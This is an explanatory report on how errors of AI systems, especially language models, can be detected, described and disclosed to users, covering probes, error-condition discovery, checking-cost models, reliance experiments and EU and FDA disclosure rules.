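A more basic problem is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured how often this happened when Llama 3 8B, a small model, answered questions from SQuAD, a reading test. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. Semantic entropy is zero in these cases, as it would be for a fact the model had learned well. The 12% is a minimum for missed errors, since nine identical wrong answers out of ten would also produce low entropy. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain, but this cannot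 help when a model has learned a falsehood and shows no uncertainty about it.

Rephrasing the question exposes some of these errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls a wrong answer a semantic illusion if rewording the question can correct it, and a confabulation if the answer stays wrong however the question is worded. If some wording produces the right answer, the model must contain the information. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulations" differently, for the errors that semantic entropy can detect. An invented birthday that changes every time but is never right would probably count under both definitions, while a misconception repeated in every answer would count only under the 2026 one.

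A user can also ask several different models, but they may have learned the same misconception from similar text. To catch an error they share, the user needs evidence from outside the models, such as a reliable document.

### Probing a model's internal activity

A probe is a small program that estimates from a language model's internal activity whether an answer is wrong. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes the simplest kind of probe, which multiplies each number in one hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

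probability of a hallucination = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)),

where *s* is the weighted sum. A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%. Developers choose the weights by training the probe on answers that they have already marked as right or wrong, while the language model itself stays unchanged. The probe can read the hidden state before the model starts to answer or after it has nearly finished.

Probes tend to work best on the middle or later layers of a model. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found the best results in layers 13 to 18 of 32 for Llama and Mistral models, and in layers 19 to 25 of 28 for Qwen models. Probes also take less computation than methods that compare responses, because they need only one pass through the model rather than at least five extra answers. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals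 into Transformer Representations* (2026), the probes took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, while generating an answer took 4.3 seconds.

A model's internal signals can differ from the confidence it states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites Miao and Ungar's finding that hidden states contain one signal related to whether the model is right and another, geometrically independent signal related to the confidence it expresses. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that a small program reading a model's activity was better than the model at deciding when to abstain.

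A probe does not rely on answers varying, so it can in principle catch an error that the model repeats every time. This works only if the hidden state for that error differs from the hidden state for a fact, and a misconception that was common in the training data may produce much the same hidden state as a fact. A probe also learns any mistakes in the marked answers used to train it, and it may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. Outsiders cannot use a probe if the developer keeps the hidden states private.

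### Finding error conditions and putting them into words

A confidence figure applies to one answer, and the user sees it only after asking. A description of when a system tends to be wrong, such as "often makes mistakes about people with irregular incomes", can help someone decide beforehand whether to use the system.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures of whether a condition is worth describing. Coverage is the share of all errors that occur under the condition. The error ratio is the number of wrong results under the condition divided by the number of right ones. In the benefits example, the software wrongly flagged 495 honest claimants, and 315 of them had irregular incomes, so the coverage of the irregular-income condition is 315/495, or 64%. The software correctly passed the other 585 honest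 claimants with irregular incomes, so the error ratio is 315/585, or 0.54.

Stringham and colleagues took 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labeled with the skill it tested, and looked for skills on which a model got at least a third of its answers wrong. Five skills met this cutoff for GPT-3.5-turbo and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one did for GPT-4o, a stronger model, and it accounted for 11.2%. These shares may be too low, because the analysis left out a skill on which accuracy was 0%. Still, many of the errors were scattered across skills on which the models were usually right.

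Most sets of test cases have no such labels, so researchers have developed automatic ways to find groups of cases with many errors. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of method. One clusters the failures and then describes each cluster. The other labels every case and then looks for labels with high error rates.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding the skills a model is weak at. A language model writes a short description of the skill each test question requires, and another program converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar skills. The method uses these lists to divide the questions into groups, then repeatedly divides those into smaller groups. A language model describes each group, and a statistical test identifies the groups where accuracy is clearly below a chosen level. If a model is poor at abstract algebra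 but good at simple sums, the method reports a weakness in abstract algebra rather than in algebra generally. On one set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini was right 75.1% of the time when counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of the time when using trigonometry to analyse shapes.

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for a model's failures by generating questions on unfamiliar topics and variations of questions the model has already got wrong. The program groups the failures by subject and by what went wrong. A language model then describes each group, using typical failures and similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. The correctly answered questions help to show where the problem stops, so the description is less likely to be too broad.

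Even so, many failures did not fit any group. Across five models, the program classified between 31.7% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 50.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of failures as noise. The program deliberately searched for these failures, so the figures may be different in ordinary use.

### Do the descriptions predict new failures?

A description that fits past failures may not predict new ones. Suppose an image program misses 60 of 400 trains photographed at night, or 15%, which is about average for the program. A search for clusters of errors could pick out 20 of those 60 photographs. Someone who looked only at those 20 might wrongly conclude that the program can't detect trains in the dark.

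*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people make this mistake. The researchers showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs, most of which an image program had failed to recognise, and asked them to describe where the program did badly. They collected new photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the program's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

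Of the 136 testable descriptions, 51% were correct. The figure was 35% when students had seen a random selection of errors, 49% when an algorithm called PlaneSpot had chosen the groups, and 73% when another algorithm, Domino, had chosen them. Only the difference between Domino and the random selection was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs in a group were no more likely to be correct. For three quarters of the groups that the algorithms had chosen, at least one of three students gave a different description from the others.

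Newer methods often have to pass an easier test. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for example, checks whether each group it finds consists mostly of cases from a single known error group. This shows that the groups are coherent, but Johnson and colleagues' results suggest that coherence is a poor guide to whether a description will hold for new cases.

Language models' errors are also hard to predict. In *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026) collected problems that Llama 3.3 70B had got wrong five times out of five, and had another model suggest what they had in common. They then tested Llama on 20 new problems for each of ten suggested weaknesses. It solved only 45% of those involving divisibility and remainders, compared with 77% of the original benchmark. But it scored above 77% on six of the ten sets, including 95% on a set meant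 to test a weakness in basic arithmetic.

Each set had only 20 problems, so chance is an unlikely explanation for only two of the four results below 77%. The comparison with the benchmark is also imperfect, because Llama wrote the new problems and they may have been easier in general. Fu and colleagues add that a description may predict failures without identifying their cause. For instance, a model might fail on divisibility problems because of how they are worded.

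Stringham and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could rediscover the weak skills they had already identified. They used a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). In their view, a 4 describes the weakness in enough detail to be useful, while a 3 often leaves out something important. A simple method, showing GPT-4o the failed problems and asking what they had in common, scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and subject. An earlier method based on clustering never scored above 3.25.

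The best evidence that the conditions under which a model errs carry over to new cases comes from Zeng and colleagues. They identified weak groups using one set of questions, then tested the same models on other questions, including some from different benchmarks. Accuracy in the weak groups generally stayed below the chosen level. But a program assigned the new questions to groups by numerical similarity, so the test does not show that a person could assign them using the written descriptions.

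Predicting success on each question directly, without the written description, may be more accurate. *PredictaBoard* (2025) compares programs called assessors, which estimate whether a language model will answer a question correctly before the model has seen it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents an assessor that people can partly interpret. A language model rated 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or specialist knowledge each question requires, with levels from 0 to 5 or more. If a model can usually handle level 2 on a scale and a question requires level 4, the assessor can predict failure, and the gap on that scale is a likely reason.

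Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 language models. Their assessors predicted success on individual questions better than assessors based on the text alone, especially for new types of task. Developers have to train a separate assessor on each new model's results, because a question that one version gets wrong may be easy for the next.

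## Why do users need to know when errors occur as well as how often?

A user who expects that an answer may be wrong can check it, but checking takes time or money. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss if nobody catches the error, and *C* the cost of a check that always succeeds. Checking prevents an average loss of *p* × *L*, so it is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

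The user should check any answer whose probability of error is greater than *C*/*L*. If checks catch only half of the errors, they prevent only half of the loss, and the cutoff doubles to 2*C*/*L*.

### What it is worth to know where the errors are

Suppose an office gets 1,000 answers from an AI system and 50 of them are wrong. An uncaught error costs $100 and a check costs $10, so checking an answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being wrong is above 10%. If the staff know only that the error rate is 5%, they should check nothing, because each check would cost $10 and save $5 on average.

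Now suppose that 40 of the errors are in 100 answers of a kind the staff can recognise, such as those about people with irregular incomes. The error rate is 40% for these answers and about 1.1% for the other 900. Checking one of the 100 saves 40 on average, while checking one of the others saves about 1.1.

| Policy | Cost of checks | Cost of uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check none | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
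| Check all | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check 100 at random | 1,000 | 4,500 | 5,500 |
| Check the 100 recognisable answers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Users warned that errors are more common for irregular incomes would also need the error rates to decide whether checking those answers is worthwhile. If only 8 of the 50 errors were in that group, its error rate would be 8%, compared with 4.7% for the other answers. The warning would still be true, but checking the group would cost 1,000 and save only 800.

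Knowing when errors occur changes the best policy only if the cutoff lies between the two groups' error rates. The cutoff depends on the cost of an uncaught error. If that cost were 1,000, the cutoff would be 1% and the staff should check everything. If it were 20, the cutoff would be 50% and they should check nothing.

A less accurate system can therefore be cheaper to use. A system with 80 errors, 75 of them in a recognisable group of 100 answers, would cost the office 1,500, while one with 50 errors scattered at random would cost 5,000. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the division between the cases a system gets right and wrong its error boundary. They argue that people learn a boundary more easily if it is simple to describe and the errors follow it consistently. "Irregular incomes" is a simple description, but 60 of the 100 answers it covers are right.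 If a description picked out exactly the 50 wrong answers, the office would spend only 500.

### How long to check

Real checks can be quick or thorough. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of having missed an error shrinks steadily over time. Suppose an error in a draft takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to fix, while an error that nobody finds costs 600 minutes later. Finding one therefore saves 590 minutes. The user should keep checking for as long as another minute is expected to save more than a minute, which gives

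checking time = *k* × ln(*q*/*q*\*), where *q*\* = *k*/*S*.

Here *q* is the probability that the draft contains an error, *k* is the average time needed to find it and *S* is the saving from finding it. Checking is worthwhile only if *q* is above the cutoff *q*\*, which is 5/590, or 0.85%. A draft with a 10% chance of an error is worth checking for about 12 minutes, and one with a 1% chance is worth checking for 50 seconds.

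A user who believes the chance of error is 1% when it is really 10% will finish about 12 minutes sooner, but the extra errors take so much time later that the user loses 33.5 minutes on average. Someone who thinks a system is ten times worse than it is loses only 7 minutes. These figures depend on Lijo's assumption about how searches work, but he proves that under any pattern of search, overestimating a system's reliability never leads to fewer missed errors.

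In this model, a user who knows the error rate checks less as the system improves, so the share of drafts with an undetected error stays at 0.85%. That share falls only once the system's own error rate is below 0.85% and the user stops checking. To be 95% confident that a system has reached this point, the user would need to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors.

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, which compared the figures in AI-written briefs with company filings. When he told it that the briefs' error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. He tested only one AI model and gave it explicit instructions about costs, so the result is not evidence about people.

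For systems that work in many steps, the timing of checks matters as well. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) simulated tasks such as shopping and image editing. Users who checked too rarely had to undo a lot of work after an error, and checking too often took more time than it saved. When each step had at most a 70% chance of being right, the best plan was to check after nearly every step.

A confidence score can serve the same purpose as a written description of the error conditions. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) gave four language models six kinds of document work from financial services, such as copying the terms of a fund or reconciling its balances. The aim was for no more than 1% of items to contain errors after human review. When the models stated no confidence, reviewers had to check every item because they had no basis for choosing which to skip. When the models cited their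 sources and stated their confidence, reviewers could aim for the same limit by checking 49% of the items.

The models that stated their confidence were slightly less accurate than the plain versions (94.8% against 96.2%), so the saving came from knowing where errors were likely. The 1% limit held in only 17 of 20 combinations of model and task. The study was small, and most of the documents were artificial.

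### Misuse, disuse and appropriate reliance

Researchers studied these problems in aircraft and control rooms long before chatbots existed. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called overreliance on a machine "misuse" and neglect of a useful one "disuse". They observed that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that designers often allow too many because they overlook the base rate. A caseworker who finds that five in six flagged claimants are honest may start ignoring all the flags.

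In the office example, accepting one of the 100 risky answers without a check is misuse, because it costs 40 on average, while a check costs 10. Checking one of the other 900 is mild disuse, because it costs 10 to prevent an average loss of 1.1.

John Lee and Katrina See (2004) argued in *Trust in Automation* that people rely on machines well when their trust matches what the machine can do. They called a match in the overall level of trust "calibration", a term statisticians also use for confidence scores. Trust should also have "resolution", meaning that it rises and falls clearly with the machine's capability, and "specificity", meaning that it applies to particular functions or moments rather than to the machine as a whole. An overall error rate can help users with calibration, but it doesn't show whether they should trust a system less at night or for handwritten forms, so they also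 need to know the conditions in which errors occur.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A hurried doctor, for example, might accept advice they do not particularly trust.

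Researchers broadly agree that appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, but they measure it differently. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten took what the pair call the traditional view, measuring only whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten followed a 2023 definition by Max Schemmer and colleagues, under which people must be able to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. The other two measured whether the system's influence improved or worsened people's decisions.

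The same use of AI advice can look good on one measure and poor on another. Suppose a doctor makes 100 diagnoses and then sees an AI system's advice on each. Both are right in 75 cases, only the system is right in 15, only the doctor is right in 5, and both are wrong in 5. A doctor who accepted all the advice would be right 90 times, which looks good on the traditional view. Schemmer's measures use only the cases where one was right and the other wrong. This doctor would score 100% for adopting the system's answer when it was better but 0% for keeping their own when that was better, so there is no evidence that the doctor can tell good advice from bad.

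All these measures depend on knowing afterwards which answers were right. The office that checks only the 100 risky answers accepts 10 wrong ones, and under the traditional view, accepting each of them would count as overreliance. But checking the other 900 answers to find those 10 would have cost 9,000 and saved 1,000. Any sensible policy for using a system that makes errors therefore includes occasional overreliance in this sense.

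### Responsibility and consent

There are also ethical reasons to tell users about errors. A caseworker who stops somebody's benefits may have to justify the decision to the claimant or a court. If the main reason was a flag from the software, the caseworker needs to know how often such flags are right. When 16% of them are right, a flag may justify a closer look at the claim, but it cannot justify stopping the payments. An employer who withholds this figure and still blames the caseworker for wrong decisions is being unfair.

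Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that American healthcare providers' groups are lobbying the Food and Drug Administration to move responsibility for these devices to developers. The groups argue that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. That is a good reason for companies to do the testing, but they would still need to share the results, because a doctor would still have to decide whether to act on the output for a particular patient.

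Another argument is that people have not consented to a risk if they do not know it exists. Someone who enters their symptoms into a symptom checker cannot sensibly choose between relying on its answer and waiting for a doctor without some idea of how often it is wrong about symptoms like theirs. This argument is weaker for decision subjects, who often have no choice about whether an organisation uses AI to judge them. A claimant who must accept the software to receive benefits has not freely consented to its errors, even if the office publishes them.

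Users can consent without reading everything. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003) that nobody can consent to every detail of a medical treatment. In her view, consent is meant to prevent deception and coercion, so patients should be able to control how much information they receive. A developer could apply this principle by stating the error rate and the main conditions in which errors occur in a few lines, with a link to the full test results.

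In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, O'Neill also argued that organisations should try to be trustworthy rather than just to be trusted. She warned that publishing large amounts of information can make it harder for people to work out whom to believe. In *Should We Trust Algorithms?* (2020), the statistician David Spiegelhalter applied her ideas to AI, arguing that people need to be able to find, understand, use and check information about an algorithm. "95% accurate" is easy to understand but almost useless to a caseworker with a flagged claim. The caseworker can use "16 of every 100 flagged claims are fraudulent", and outsiders can check that figure if the vendor also publishes how it tested the software.

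A group of experts appointed by the European Commission similarly wrote in the voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that when a system cannot avoid occasional errors, it should be able to indicate how likely they are. They also recommended telling users about a system's accuracy and limitations in a way that suits their use of it.

### Objections to telling users

Many users might not understand figures about errors. Even physicians often misjudge what a positive mammogram means, and Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that an everyday user would know what to make of an 85% score on MMLU, a standard test of language models. They recommend simpler summaries of how a system is likely to perform. This is a good reason to avoid some kinds of figures, but users can understand that five in six flagged claimants are honest without calculating anything. Not every user has to apply the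 checking rule either, since a manager could apply it once and tell caseworkers to check every flag for a claimant with an irregular income.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found in experiments that descriptions of a system's failures could improve how well people performed with it, though not in every situation.

Another objection is that numbers leave out the uncertainty that matters most in some professions. *Beyond Quantification* (Flynn, 2025) summarises this argument from a paper by Sylvie Delacroix and colleagues. A medical system might assess a patient's symptoms with high confidence but miss signs of domestic abuse. A teacher may have to decide whether a student has misunderstood a text or interpreted it from a different cultural perspective. Delacroix and colleagues argue that a percentage cannot express this kind of doubt and may give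 a false sense of clarity.

Delacroix and colleagues are probably right about the limits of percentages, though they accept that percentages are useful for some questions, such as whether an infection is bacterial. But their argument supports describing in words the conditions under which errors occur. A doctor warned that a system does not consider the social causes of an injury would know when to ask further questions. Delacroix and colleagues want systems to prompt doctors in this way, and professions to decide together how the systems should express uncertainty.

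Telling users when errors occur can save them more than reducing the number of errors, though a developer might say its money is better spent on the reduction. In the office example, halving the errors would cut the cost from 5,000 to 2,500 if the staff knew nothing about when errors occurred. Telling them about the risky group would cut it to 2,000 without improving the system. Doing both would cut it to 1,500, if 20 of the 25 remaining errors were in the same 100 answers. These results depend on the errors being concentrated. If errors were spread evenly over all the answers, users would gain nothing from a description of when they occur, though they would still benefit greatly from a better system.

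The objection is strongest for very accurate systems in low-stakes work. A system that made one error in 1,000 answers would cost the office only 100, so checks could save little. But users can't know that a system is this good unless someone has measured its error rate and told them. Ibrahim and colleagues add that as systems improve, their remaining errors may look more convincing and be harder to notice. Developers also have to find out where a system fails before they can fix it, so they should already be doing much of the work that disclosure requires.

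### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires providers of these systems to supply instructions that state the expected level of accuracy, the known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, "when appropriate", how the system performs for particular groups of people. *Article 15* also requires providers to declare the accuracy level and the metrics used, but does not mention those circumstances.

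These instructions go to the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. In the benefits example, that is the office, not the caseworker. Article 14 of the Act also requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limitations and be aware of the danger of relying on it too much. But an amendment in July 2026 weakened the general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support such knowledge.

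The Act does not specify which measures of accuracy a provider must use, so a vendor could declare overall accuracy but omit the share of flags that are right, the figure a caseworker most needs. The Act's introductory *Recital 74*, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, urges providers to make the information clear and free of misleading statements. Stricter general rules would be hard to write. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the European think tank CERRE, points out that the Act covers so many technologies and uses that criteria suitable for all of them are hard to find.

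Neither article applies yet. The July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Under the amended *Article 113*, both will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as benefits and recruitment. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

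In the United States, some medical AI already has to come with information about both how often it makes errors and when. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 892.2090, covers software that helps doctors detect and diagnose disease on medical images. The labelling must summarise the results of performance tests and describe situations in which the software may fail or do worse than expected, for example with poor images or certain groups of patients.

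In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI medical devices in general, which recommends including performance figures and known limitations in the labelling. FDA guidance is not legally binding, even when final. In an agenda from early 2026, the FDA put the final version on its "B-list" of documents to publish if resources allow. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Rules for devices that use generative AI are at an earlier stage. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to evaluate and monitor these devices.

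| Provision | How often errors occur | When they occur | Who receives the information | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Yes | Yes | Organisations using high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | No | Organisations using high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 21 CFR 892.2090 | Yes | Yes | Clinicians using diagnostic imaging software | In force |
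| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Users of AI medical devices | Not binding |

These provisions do not require anyone to give the error rates to a claimant, or to a patient whose doctor uses the software. They also do not cover most everyday uses of chatbots, such as asking for a historical date or a news summary.

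## Do people rely on AI better when they are told about its errors?

Information about a system's errors is useful only if people act on it sensibly. Researchers test whether they do by giving this information to some participants and comparing their decisions with those of participants who did not get it. Many of these experiments measure how much people rely on the system, but fewer measure whether they rely on it when it is right, which has more effect on the quality of their decisions.

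Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and users accept 90. Its developer tests two messages about errors, and each lowers the number they accept to 70. A user makes a mistake by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 72 | 18 | 90 | 26 |
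| Message A | 56 | 14 | 70 | 38 |
| Message B | 68 | 2 | 70 | 14 |

Message A made users equally suspicious of every answer, so they made more mistakes than before, while message B helped them recognise the wrong answers. An experiment that counted only accepted answers would show the same effect for both messages.

### Error rates

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool got one, three or five of them wrong, depending on the group, and participants saw a summary of its results. They then looked at sketches of other diagrams and bid to have the tool draw each one. A correct diagram would earn them 50 cents.

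The rules encouraged honest bids. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought a try at that price rather than at their bid. For someone who thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success, a try is worth 30 cents on average. If they bid 20 cents, they could miss a chance to buy at 25, and if they bid 40, they might have to buy at 35.

People bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If they had expected the tool to go on succeeding 90%, 70% or 50% of the time, and had not minded risk, they would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents. The actual bids were lower and closer together. But participants wrote their own instructions for the new diagrams, so they may have doubted their own wording as well as the tool, and many people dislike gambles. So the experiment is good evidence that people rely less on a tool after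 seeing it fail more often, but it can't show whether they reduced their reliance by the right amount.

An older set of experiments separated the accuracy a developer states from the accuracy users observe. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. People made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. The researchers told some of them that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate in earlier tests, and gave others no accuracy figure. Everyone saw the same model predictions, so any difference between the groups came from the stated figure.

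People who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched to its answer more often than the others. Those who had read 60% or 70% behaved much like those given no figure. Halfway through, the researchers revealed that the model had been right in 80% of the first 20 cases. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before this, and about 1.4% afterwards.

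In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model was right in only 55% of the first 20 cases for some participants. Once they knew this, it made no detectable difference whether the researchers had stated an accuracy of 60% or 90%. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, confirmed that participants followed a model more after seeing it do well, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

A published error rate therefore has the most influence on people who have not yet used a system, and a misleading figure can also harm them most. Yin and colleagues found an effect only on how much people relied on the model. Its predictions were equally good in every group, so people who followed them more often because of a higher accuracy figure had not become better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

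Seeing a system's errors can also put people off using it, even when it performs better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with a total of 2,367 people. Participants forecast how well business students had done, or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own, would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some had seen how the model's earlier forecasts compared with the true results.

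The model was the better choice in every experiment. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. In the first experiment, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 from the model's forecasts and $1.38 from their own. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both the model's results and a person's, 610 saw the model do better. Even they chose the model less often than people who hadn't seen it perform, although in one of the four relevant experiments the difference could have been due to chance.

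The lower bids for the diagram tool are not clear evidence of the same aversion, because a tool that fails half the time is worth less than one that fails a tenth of the time. In the forecasting experiments, by contrast, relying less on the model was a mistake. Publishing the error rate of the human alternative as well might help, but many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw both sets of errors side by side and still preferred the person.

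### Error conditions

People can sometimes learn from experience when a system tends to be wrong. In a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues, participants decided whether products on an imaginary assembly line were defective. They could accept an AI system's recommendation or do the work themselves, and accepting a wrong recommendation cost more than accepting a right one earned. They gradually learned from feedback where the system failed. They did better when the errors fit a short rule, such as products of a certain shape and colour, and when the system failed consistently in those cases.

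The rule may not have to match human ideas of difficulty. Anthis and colleagues placed the diagram tool's errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more by making the tool seem unpredictable. But bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate strange weaknesses if they can see the pattern clearly. People rely without hesitation on a calculator, for example, which is far better than any person at arithmetic but useless for almost everything else.

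People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI may have been an exception. After seeing five errors, they bid less if the errors were on easy tasks than if they were on hard ones. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs another test. The main comparison averages the bids for easy and hard diagrams, so it doesn't show whether participants learned to bid more for the kind the tool could draw.

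A written description can save users from discovering the pattern themselves. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) told participants how well an AI performed on particular kinds of case. They tested these descriptions on 225 people in three tasks: detecting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The descriptions could make people's decisions more accurate in two ways, by helping them notice the AI's failures and by encouraging them to rely on it where it was more accurate. Like message B, the descriptions improved how people relied on the AI.

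*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) is a review that lists 18 studies. It counts this experiment among the more promising results but notes that evidence on descriptions of where AI fails is still limited.

Stringham and colleagues looked for the mathematical skills on which language models are weak and taught people about a model's failures, with more mixed results. Participants became better at anticipating when the model was likely to be wrong, but the combined accuracy of person and model did not improve.

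One possible reason is that someone who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. Suppose a description leads users to reject ten wrong answers and four right ones. If they can solve half of these problems themselves, they gain five right answers and lose two. If they can solve only a quarter, they gain 2.5 on average and lose three, so the description makes their results slightly worse even though it is informative. Descriptions should therefore help most when users have a good alternative, such as their own expertise or a reliable source.

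The description also has to be correct. Researchers can ensure this in an experiment, but only about half of the descriptions that Johnson and colleagues collected from computer science students were correct when tested on new photographs.

### Confidence in each answer

Without other information, people tend to overestimate how often language models are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed participants models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and asked how likely the answers were to be right. The participants' estimates were too high, and longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

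The researchers then reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence. This brought people's estimates closer to the truth and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiments measured what people believed about the answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how people would use those answers.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When the AI's answers included first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more of the questions right. They seem to have improved because they accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. A small change in how doubt is worded may therefore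 determine whether people act on it.

Uncertainty figures were less successful in a later experiment with similar questions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw an uncertainty figure for each answer, a third saw a figure for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the most uncertain words shaded in red. All participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

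| Uncertainty shown | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| For the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| For each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| For each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

The shading increased overall agreement from 67% to 73%, but agreement rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers. The gains and losses almost cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

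Figures for each step did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but they led people to check less. People clicked on a link for 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the figures may have been clear enough for people to judge the answers without outside sources. Since accuracy didn't improve, the figures may also have given people a false sense that they had already checked.

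Uncertainty figures could still be useful despite the experiment's results. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the model's own estimates without selecting for quality, and such estimates are often overconfident. The answers were also hard to check. One participant described verifying the information carefully and was very confident in the results, but got only half the questions right.

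*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a slightly more hopeful result for visual puzzles. People alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and people with various kinds of AI support solved 53.5% to 60.5%. Those who saw the AI's probabilities recovered from 37.5% of its wrong predictions, compared with 16.2% for those who saw written explanations. But they agreed with fewer of its right predictions, 75.8% versus 84.2%. None of these differences between kinds of support was statistically significant.

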